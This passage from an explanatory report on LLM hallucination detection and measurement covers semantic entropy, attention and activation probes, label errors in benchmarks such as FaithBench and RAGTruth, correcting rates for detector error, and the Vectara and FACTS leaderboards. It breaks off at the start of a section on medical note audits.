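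To test the method, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. The detector's scores for whole passages correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.78, and the version that needs less computation reached 0.74. Scores based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its own words reached at most 0.58. When the judge instead compared each sentence with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86, so one short reference text was more useful than 20 samples. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and current models make far fewer errors on this kind of task.

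### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go together as answers to a question about the capital of France. The measure is:

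semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full method calculates p(c) from the model's probabilities for the sampled answers. A simpler version, which worked about as well, uses the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a model answers the question "Who was the mother of Afonso II of Portugal?" ten times. The answers are invented for this example.

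| Meaning | Sample wordings | Answers | p(c) | −p(c) ln p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urraca of Castile (his wife) | "Queen Urraca"; "It was Urraca of Castile" | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Dulce of Barcelona (his mother) | "Dulce"; "His mother was Dulce of Barcelona" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Matilda of Savoy (his grandmother) | "Matilda of Savoy"; "Queen Matilda" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The semantic entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different meaning. A program that compared exact wording would calculate an entropy of 2.30 for ten differently phrased answers, even if they all named Dulce.

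A high value is a sign that the model is unreliable on this question, but it doesn't identify the correct answer. SelfCheckGPT scores individual statements. With these ten samples, it would give 0.7 to a sentence naming Dulce, the correct answer, and 0.5 to one naming Urraca. The correct answer would look more suspicious because fewer samples agree with it.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program counted two meanings and flagged a question that the model had answered correctly.

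Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six models, all from 2023. Its average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping by meaning and 0.5 for guessing. One of the five sets normally comes with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld them because the models made too few errors when given them. The 0.79 is therefore evidence about factual errors in answers from memory, not about errors against a source.

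Longer texts need an extra step. If a model writes someone's biography twice, the two versions may differ without disagreeing, because one covers the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues took GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, split each into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. They expected a similar adaptation to work for summaries but didn't test one.

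### Errors that the model repeats

If all ten answers had named Urraca, the semantic entropy would have been zero and the method would have missed the error, as would SelfCheckGPT. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect "confabulations", which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They say it isn't meant for consistent errors, such as misconceptions that a model learned from its training data.

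*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or more. If this pattern continues as models improve, repeated errors will make up a growing share of all errors, and comparing samples will catch a shrinking share. All four types of detector in the study had significant trouble with repeated errors. Adding signals from inside a second model helped, because different models often repeat different errors.

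Repeated sampling can also miss errors against a source when the model makes the same error every time. Given the text that wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001, a model that has learned the true date well may answer 1998 all ten times. Its strong memory makes the answers consistent, so their semantic entropy is zero even though every answer contradicts the source. Sampling would also miss a true addition that the model consistently repeats from memory, such as the statement that Belfast is in the United Kingdom. It would miss a consistent misreading too. For example, if something in the article about the transit plan leads a model to take Mayor Ortiz for an opponent, the model may make the same mistake in every sample.

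Sampling should be more likely to catch an invented detail, such as the temple that Llama named in the Steve Jobs example, if nothing in the source or the model's memory makes one name more likely than another. But many differences between sampled summaries are harmless, because two good summaries of an article can include different details. SelfCheckGPT's judge would still count a sample that omits a detail as failing to support it.

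### Attention to the source

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. If the heads give little weight to the source text while the model is writing a claim, the claim may come from what the model learned in training.

Hajji and colleagues, in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested whether attention could find the errors that sampling misses. Like Bang and colleagues, they call a hallucination extrinsic if it has no basis in the training data and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or goes beyond it. They used different data for each type:

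- For extrinsic hallucinations, they used the short Wikipedia questions from HalluLens and its questions about things that do not exist.
- For intrinsic hallucinations, they used questions from SQuAD 2.0 whose answers are missing from the accompanying passage, and two parts of FaithEval. In one part the passage contradicts a known fact, and in the other it contradicts itself.

Their detector adapts an existing method called RAUQ, whose developers had noticed that certain heads give less weight to the previous token when a model is about to make an error. It computes a confidence score c for each token in the answer:

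c(current token) = α × p + (1 − α) × a × c(previous token)

Here p is the model's probability for the current token, a is an attention weight, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose α is 0.5, p is 0.8 and the previous token's confidence was 0.9. With an attention weight of 0.6, the new confidence is 0.67. With a weight of 0.1, it falls to about 0.45, which carries over to the next token. The detector averages the negative logarithms of these confidence values across the answer and takes the highest result from any layer.

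In the original method, a is the weight on the previous token. Hajji and colleagues also tried the average weight on all the input tokens, which they expected to show how much the model relied on the source, and the average weight on all earlier tokens. They compared these versions with semantic entropy and other methods on six open models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters.

Semantic entropy did best on the extrinsic tests, while sampling did poorly on the intrinsic ones. The published figures for Qwen2.5 7B on the passages that contradict themselves show how large the gap could be:

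| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.47 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's words were to the model) | 0.50 |
| RAUQ, attention to the previous token | 0.71 |
| RAUQ, average attention to the input | 0.72 |
| RAUQ, average attention to all earlier tokens | 0.72 |

The poor result for sampling is believable because a model misled by one of SQuAD's unanswerable questions may be misled every time. Farquhar and colleagues had left these questions out because they were designed to induce mistakes.

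The case for using attention to the source is weaker. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so their average over a 200-token passage can't be more than 0.005. The second part of the formula therefore contributes almost nothing, and the score depends mainly on the model's word probabilities. Hajji and colleagues attribute the near-identical results of their two averages to low attention weights. But perplexity also depends on word probabilities and scored only 0.50, so it isn't clear where the improvement comes from. The original version, which uses only the previous token, did nearly as well.

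The test design may also have favoured the attention methods. Hajji and colleagues chose α to maximise the AUC on the same benchmarks they report. They also pooled the data sets before computing their main scores, which raises a detector's score if it can tell one data set from another. With Mistral 7B, for instance, one version of the detector scored unanswerable questions between answerable ones and questions about things that don't exist. The signal was harder to distinguish within SQuAD alone.

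All the tests used question answering, so they don't show whether attention can be used to find errors in summaries. A summary that reverses a relation would probably be hard to detect this way, because the model may attend strongly to the right source sentence and still misstate it.

### Whether the model recognises a name

Other detectors use a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of small Gemma and Llama models for signs that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

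The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

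These features affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, Gemma refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a fictitious player it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which probably makes it harder for the model to retrieve facts about it.

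A separate feature in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, predicted before the answer began whether it would be wrong, with an AUC of 0.73. On ordinary text, the feature was active for phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. A model's answers about its own knowledge may be less reliable. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

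Name recognition is relevant to factual errors in answers from memory, but it is a poor guide to whether a source supports a claim. A local news story may mention many people the model has never encountered, and a faithful summary still has to name them. If a person is famous, the model may rely on its stored knowledge instead of the article.

### From questions to summaries

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 data sets, including XSum, with four main models. The table gives the AUC for seven detectors with two of the models. The question-answering figures are averages over eight data sets.

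| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, questions | Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | Qwen3 8B, questions | Qwen3 8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| SAPLMA (classifier trained on activations) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
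| PRISM (the same, with a guiding prompt) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| ICR Probe (classifier trained on activations and attention) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Every detector in the table did worse on summaries. The highest summarisation score for any detector with any of the four models was 0.70, from SelfCheckGPT with Llama 3.2 3B, a pairing that did equally well on questions. That score is based on 200 summaries and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77. Faujdar and Kadvani found a similar drop for detectors that do read the source, partly because the researchers had truncated the sources.

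Semantic entropy detects errors in summaries about as well as guessing, probably because two summaries of the same article seldom entail each other. Nearly every sample then forms its own group, whether or not it contains an error. Its scores on questions are also well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, but Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten and a different entailment model and question types.

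Even the low scores may overstate how well the detectors work. Li and colleagues used the test data to decide whether a high or a low detector output should count as a sign of hallucination, so a detector that would have scored 0.48 appears as 0.52. A user without labelled examples couldn't tell which to use.

The labels may explain part of the drop. GPT-4o mini produced them by comparing each output with reference answers, and for XSum the reference is the journalist's sentence, which often contains details missing from the article. A faithful summary could therefore receive the wrong label.

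Li and colleagues trained the classifiers separately for each data set, so the comparison doesn't show how well a detector trained on questions would work on summaries. Using a detector on a different kind of text could well lower the scores further. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations for one set of questions and tested it on another, its performance fell.

### Access, cost and thresholds

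Someone using a commercial model through a website can usually see only its text, which leaves repeated sampling and asking the model how confident it is. Calculating perplexity requires the word probabilities, and methods based on attention or activations require access to the model's internals, which usually means having its weights. A different model's probabilities are a poor substitute. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA 30B to score GPT-3's passages, the correlation with human judgements was at most 0.36, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3's own probabilities.

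Almost anyone can use sampling, but it takes much more computation. In Li and colleagues' measurements with Llama 3.2 3B, processing up to 100 examples took 4.5 seconds for perplexity and about 440 seconds for either semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT's entailment version. The version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a language model as judge takes even more computation. The GPT-3 passages had eight sentences on average, so checking one against 20 samples took about 160 judgements, in addition to generating the samples. Fewer samples may be enough, since with four the correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

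An AUC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but using the detector also requires choosing the score at which it flags an answer. That threshold depends on settings such as the number of samples. A semantic entropy of 1.7 is possible with ten samples but not with five, where the maximum is ln 5, or about 1.61. The threshold also depends on the model, because models differ in how they spread their probabilities and how much their answers vary.

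A classifier trained on one model's activations has to be retrained for another model, and the same method may then work much less well. In OpenHalDet, one such classifier, SEP, had an AUC of 0.81 on questions with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.65 with Qwen3 8B. A developer who replaces a model therefore needs to retrain the classifier on new answers, labelled by checking them against a source or an outside authority.

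## From human labels to a hallucination rate

Researchers test detectors against human labels, so mistakes in the labels make it hard to tell how good a detector is. Those mistakes also affect published hallucination rates, because the rates come either from human labels or from a detector whose makers measured its accuracy against human labels.

### Summaries on which detectors disagreed

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label ten models' summaries of 66 passages, 660 summaries in all. The passages came from a leaderboard run by Vectara, which employed most of the researchers and sells software for answering questions from documents. The researchers wanted hallucinations that programs find hard to detect, so they ran five detectors on the summaries and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed passages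 that contained stray captions or advertisements, or that required knowledge of European sport.

Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, marked each suspicious span with one of three labels:

- *Benign* means that the source doesn't support the span, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would accept it.
- *Questionable* means that people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
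- *Unwanted* means a clear hallucination that isn't benign.

A summary with no marked spans is *consistent*. Any other summary takes the worst label among its spans. From worst to least bad, the labels are unwanted, questionable and benign.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the two clear labels, consistent and unwanted, alpha was 0.748. It fell to 0.679 when they counted benign summaries as consistent, and to 0.58 when they added questionable as a third category. These figures overstate how well the annotators agreed independently, because they had discussed their disagreements first. When they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

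The borderline labels also change the ranking of models. The table gives the percentage of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated under three definitions, with the model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.34 (1) | 52.46 (1) | 65.57 (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.26 (2) | 54.10 (2) | 62.30 (1) |
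| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.54 (3) | 55.74 (3) | 67.21 (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.18 (4) | 62.30 (5) | 83.61 (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.46 (5) | 59.02 (4) | 65.57 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.10 (6) | 70.49 (6) | 80.33 (6) |
| Phi-3 mini | 63.93 (7) | 73.77 (7) | 78.69 (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.85 (8) | 78.69 (9) | 85.25 (9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.49 (9) | 75.41 (8) | 83.61 (7) |
| Command R | 73.77 (10) | 83.61 (10) | 93.44 (10) |

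Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place to joint seventh, because 21 percent of its summaries contain nothing worse than a benign addition. Which column to use depends on whether the reader accepts true additions.

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/61, so the table seems to use 61 summaries per model, not 66. With so few summaries, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Claude and Llama 3.1 8B differ by three summaries in the first column. The rates also don't measure how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use, since the sample was deliberately hard and the models date from 2024.

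Detectors did little better than guessing on these summaries. GPT-4 Turbo had the best balanced accuracy, at 57.7 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 44.9 percent. The scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose summaries that five detectors disagreed about, so at least one of the five had to be wrong on each. But MiniCheck, which wasn't used in the selection, reached only 55.0 percent at best, so the summaries seem to be hard for other detectors too.

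### Marking the words

FaithBench is small because careful labelling is expensive. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 17,790 responses from six 2023 models. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from database records and customer reviews.

Two annotators marked the hallucinated spans in each response, and a third reviewed the response if their marks differed considerably. One question was about how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the source, 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. A model recommended "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked those words as a contradiction.

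RAGTruth divides both contradictions and unsupported additions, which it calls "baseless information", into evident and subtle cases. A wrong number is an evident contradiction, while a word that makes an event sound more serious than it was could be a subtle one. Additions that may be true, such as the name of a local police officer, count as hallucinations but are also marked "implicit_true". Anyone who accepts true additions can use this mark to exclude them from the hallucination count, but would still have to check which ones are true.

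The two annotators agreed 91.8 percent of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8 percent of the time on the spans. If each annotator flagged 43 percent of responses, the overall rate in the collection, they would agree on about half by chance, so 91.8 percent corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.83.

Because RAGTruth records every span, it can show how much a ranking depends on the unit of counting. Each model wrote 2,965 responses.

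| Model | Responses with a hallucination (%) | Hallucinated spans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 533 |
| GPT-4 | 13.7 | 485 |
| Llama 2 70B | 47.0 | 2,608 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.6 | 3,799 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.8 | 3,302 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.9 | 3,562 |

Mistral has the highest share of faulty responses, but Llama 2 13B has the most hallucinated spans. GPT-4 has fewer spans than GPT-3.5 but slightly more faulty responses. In the business descriptions, GPT-4 produced fewer hallucinated spans than GPT-3.5 (354 against 384) but more per hundred words (0.27 against 0.18) because it wrote less.

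The task made an even bigger difference. The annotators found hallucinations in 29 percent of the answers to questions, 30 percent of the news summaries and 69 percent of the business descriptions. Many of the errors in the descriptions came from misreading the database format. For example, some models treated an empty field as a "no" and wrote that a restaurant had no Wi-Fi when its Wi-Fi field was empty.

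### When the label is wrong

Most collections give each summary a single label, and annotators are supposed to fail a summary if any sentence in it is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* (August 2026) argues that they often pass a summary that is mostly right. The study had five open models judge every sentence in four collections, then combined the verdicts for each summary either by taking the lowest, which is the strict rule, or by averaging them.

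In two of the collections, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the average matched the existing labels better than the lowest verdict for all five models. With Qwen3-32B on HaluEval, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest verdict. In the other two, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the average did better for three of the five models. Model errors could also produce this pattern, because a single false alarm ruins the lowest verdict but barely changes the average. To rule this out, the researchers calculated how error-prone a model could be before the comparison stopped being valid, and all five were within the limit.

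HaluEval is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It used the reference summaries that came with the news articles as its "faithful" summaries and assumed they were correct. Errors in them can't show that an annotator was averaging, because no annotator had judged them.

The study also counted summaries labelled faithful in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2 percent of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7 percent in DiverSumm, 14 percent in HaluEval and 40 percent in AggreFact-Other. In AggreFact-Other, a reviewer checked 28 of the flagged sentences and confirmed errors in 22. If that sample is typical, around three in ten of the summaries labelled faithful in that collection contain an error. Scoring against these labels penalises a detector that correctly finds those errors and makes one that misses an occasional bad sentence look more accurate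 than it is.

Atasoy and colleagues (May 2026) tried to repair such labels by re-examining cases where GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. The two reviewers agreed on 88 percent of the 41 such cases in QAGS-C, then discussed the rest. The revised labels raised the share of summaries marked as hallucinated from 51.9 to 56.2 percent. Measured accuracy rose from 87.7 to 96.2 percent for Gemini and from 86.0 to 90.2 percent for GPT-5 Mini, which widened Gemini's lead from 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points.

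Some of that improvement may come from the procedure. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they could see the models' explanations. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote decided the label, and the two models being tested each had one of the five votes. The researchers did not review cases where both models agreed with the original label, so labels that both models also got wrong stayed in the data. For SummEval, they reviewed only the first 100 of 242 disputed cases and assumed the rest would turn out the same way.

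Annotators still mislabel many sentences after training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, the last of which counts as faithful. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77 percent of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89 percent of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 87 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent, and less often if they found the same sentences confusing.

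### From sentences to summaries

A rate per sentence can look very different from a rate per summary. If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing an error, and errors are independent, then for a summary of *n* sentences:

share of summaries with an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2 percent of sentences contain an error, about 18 percent of ten-sentence summaries contain at least one, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. Conversely, if 10 percent of ten-sentence summaries contain an error, about 1 percent of the sentences do.

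Errors may not be independent, since one mistake can lead to others. When errors cluster, fewer summaries contain any, so the rate per summary is lower. If 2 percent of sentences are wrong, the rate for ten-sentence summaries could be anywhere from 2 percent, if the bad summaries are wrong in every sentence, to 20 percent, if no summary has more than one error.

RAGTruth's counts allow a rough test of whether hallucinated spans occur independently of one another. If spans were distributed randomly across responses, with an average of *m* per response, the share of responses with at least one span would be 1 − e^(−*m*).

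| Task | Average spans per response | Share with a hallucination, if random (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.37 | 31 | 30 |
| Answers to questions | 0.49 | 39 | 29 |
| Business descriptions | 1.50 | 78 | 69 |

Assuming that errors are independent gives a good approximation for the summaries but overestimates the other two rates. The errors cluster partly because the table pools models that make few errors with models that make many, so more of the errors fall in the second group's responses.

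The length of the source can matter too. When Niu and colleagues divided the articles into three groups by length, summaries of the shortest articles averaged 0.29 hallucinated spans and summaries of the longest averaged 0.44. Answers to questions showed no such trend. Anyone comparing published rates should therefore check the lengths of both the sources and the outputs.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

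When a detector does the labelling, the share of outputs it flags is not the share that are hallucinated. Two numbers describe its mistakes. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated outputs that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean outputs that it passes. The flagged outputs consist of real hallucinations and false alarms:

flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

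Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10 percent of a model's summaries. The true rate is then (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7 percent. Out of 1,000 summaries, 67 contain hallucinations, and the detector catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 clean ones, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

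If the specificity is 0.92 instead, the same 10 percent corresponds to a true rate of only 2.8 percent. At 0.90, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Below 0.90, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one of the numbers is wrong for these summaries.

Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of labelled data. If the detector passes 95 percent of 200 clean summaries, the margin of error is about 3 points. The specificity could then be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98, and the true hallucination rate anywhere from 2.8 to 10.3 percent, before allowing for mistakes in the human labels.

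A detector's sensitivity also varies with the type of hallucination. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) measured how many of the hallucinated characters in RAGTruth one detector caught, and found 76 percent for evident unsupported additions but 16 percent for evident contradictions. The researchers suspect that additions are easier to spot because they often contain information that appears nowhere in the source.

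Contradictions make up a larger share of the errors in summaries than in answers to questions, and the detector also missed more of the additions in summaries. Overall, it caught 83 percent of the hallucinated characters in answers but only 38 percent in summaries. A developer who measured sensitivity on answers and used it to correct a rate for summaries would get a rate that is much too low. In the earlier example, lowering the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.40 raises the estimated true rate from 6.7 to 14.3 percent. The same problem can distort a comparison of models, because a model that mostly contradicts its sources would look better than one that mostly adds to them.

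### Vectara's leaderboard

Several organisations publish rankings of how faithful models are to a source. Vectara has run one since 2023, in which models summarise articles and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores the summaries. The original version used about 1,000 articles. As models improved, the best models' scores bunched together, and in late 2025 the company launched a harder version.

The new version has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are fairly simple, like a news story about panic attacks. The rest are more complex, like an excerpt from the reference manual for an electronic device. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge, and to write no more than a fifth of the passage's length.

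The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that HHEM scores below its usual threshold of 0.5. It excludes refusals, though Vectara also publishes an answer rate and requires one of at least 95 percent for its list of the top 25. Even a few refusals can lower a model's hallucination rate substantially. If a model would get 8 articles in 100 wrong but refuses 5 of those 8, its rate is 3 ÷ 95, or 3.2 percent, instead of 8 percent.

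At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, had a rate of 13.6 percent and did not rank in the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. Vectara notes that several of the models with high rates are built to reason before they answer, but these models differ from the others in many ways, so the ranking can't show that reasoning is the cause.

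Vectara sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement ends by offering both to readers. High hallucination rates make these products look more necessary, though selling them gives the company no obvious reason to favour one model over another. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the scores, because the articles are private. Keeping them private stops developers from training models on them, but it also stops anyone else from labelling the summaries by hand.

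Some evidence suggests that HHEM ranks models sensibly. The ten FaithBench models appear in nearly the same order on Vectara's original leaderboard as when they are ranked by unwanted hallucinations, as judged by people (rank correlation 0.90). Yet the commercial version, HHEM-2.1, had a balanced accuracy of only 55.7 percent on the FaithBench summaries. A detector can judge difficult cases poorly and still rank models roughly correctly if its mistakes affect all the models about equally.

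The rates are harder to trust than the ranking. HHEM flagged only 3.3 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so false alarms can't be common for that model. But if HHEM missed half of the model's hallucinations, the true rate could be as high as 6.6 percent. The announcement doesn't give HHEM's sensitivity or specificity on the new articles, so readers can't correct the rates for either kind of error.

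### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, a set of 1,719 prompts that each contain a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. People wrote the prompts about texts of up to 32,000 tokens in finance, law, medicine, retail and technology. The tasks include summarising, answering questions and rewriting text.

Language models judge the responses. A response fails if any claim that needs support has none in the prompt. It also fails if it doesn't properly answer the request, because a model could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing. Asked for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell, one model replied, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue," which is faithful to the document but useless. Because such replies also lower the score, subtracting it from 100 percent doesn't give a hallucination rate.

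In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts but replaced the three original judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They tested each judge on 320 human-labelled responses. The counts below follow from the accuracy figures they report.

| Judge | Caught, of 68 unfaithful responses | Wrongly flagged, of 252 faithful responses | Share flagged overall (%) |
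|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 36 |

The true share of unfaithful responses was 21 percent. Gemini's estimate was close, but only because it had nearly as many false alarms as missed hallucinations. A program that labeled every response faithful would have been right more often than either judge, but it would have detected no hallucinations.

The final leaderboard score averages the two judges, which on average passed only 78 percent of the faithful responses. If they made mistakes at the same rates for every model, a model that never hallucinated would score about 78 percent. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 as the leader in March 2026, with 76.17 percent. On that assumption, the correction formula would convert its 24 percent failure rate to a true hallucination rate of about 5 percent.

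But the same calculation for OpenAI's o3, which scored 36.2 percent, gives a true rate of 116 percent. So the judges' error rates can't be the same for every model, unless o3 failed mostly by not answering the request. Either way, the 5 percent figure isn't a measurement of GPT-5.2's rate. To correct a model's score properly, someone would need to label a sample of that model's own responses.

The judge models may also score their own answers too highly. Cheng and colleagues average the scores of two judges to reduce this bias, but averaging doesn't remove it. The two judges ranked second and third in their results, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, though this may be because they are good at the task. Google also runs the leaderboard that ranks its own models, much as Vectara scores models with its own product.

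Different leaderboards can give the same model very different rates. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports results from FaithJudge, a language model that judges a summary after reading human annotations of other summaries of the same passage. Under FaithJudge, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 6.3 percent and GPT-4.1 had one of 11.9 percent. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini failed 30 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 54 percent of the time. Gemini does better on both leaderboards, but the percentages depend on the documents, the tasks and the judge.

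### Are faithful models also accurate about the world?

Cheng and colleagues tested the same 15 models on FACTS Parametric, which asks short factual questions without supplying a document. The questions reflect what many users want to know, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, and all have answers in Wikipedia. The set includes only questions that five open models had failed to answer, so the scores are low by design.

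The table lists eight of the models in order of grounding score. The last column is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions, so it may include a few answers the grader couldn't decide on.

| Model | Grounding score | World questions answered correctly (%) | World questions answered wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 31 | 64 |
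| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 56 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76 | 22 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 31 | 56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 52 | 45 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57 | 41 |

A model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second of the 15 models on grounding but answers almost two-thirds of the world questions wrongly. The model o3 ranks fourth on world questions and fourteenth on grounding. The rank correlation between the grounding score and the share of correct answers is 0.28. With only 15 models, a correlation below about 0.5 can't be distinguished from chance.

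Abstentions also affect the comparison. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68 percent of the world questions, so it has the second-lowest share of correct answers but the lowest share of wrong ones. If we rank models by how few wrong answers they give, the correlation with grounding rises to 0.43. That is still not clearly different from chance, but there could be a modest link between being faithful to a source and being cautious about facts.

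A weak relationship makes sense, because a model can summarise a document about an unfamiliar subject without any stored knowledge of it, and a model that knows more about the subject can add more that isn't in the document. Vectara's results are consistent with this. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on world questions but a hallucination rate four times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led on grounding, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on world questions with 78.93 percent.

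The main FACTS ranking hides these differences because it averages both tests with two others, on images and web search. In the 2025 results, o3 came fifth overall with 52.0 and Claude 4.5 Opus sixth with 51.3. Someone choosing a model to summarise documents might think o3 is slightly better, although its grounding score was 26 points lower.

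## Audits of summaries and sourced answers in medicine, law and news

A wrong dose in a patient's notes matters more than a wrong date in a news summary, but leaderboards count all errors equally. In audits of professional work, experts often judge how serious each error is as well as how common it is. Audit methods differ so much that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies.

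### Notes from a doctor's consultation

The 1.47 percent comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

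| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
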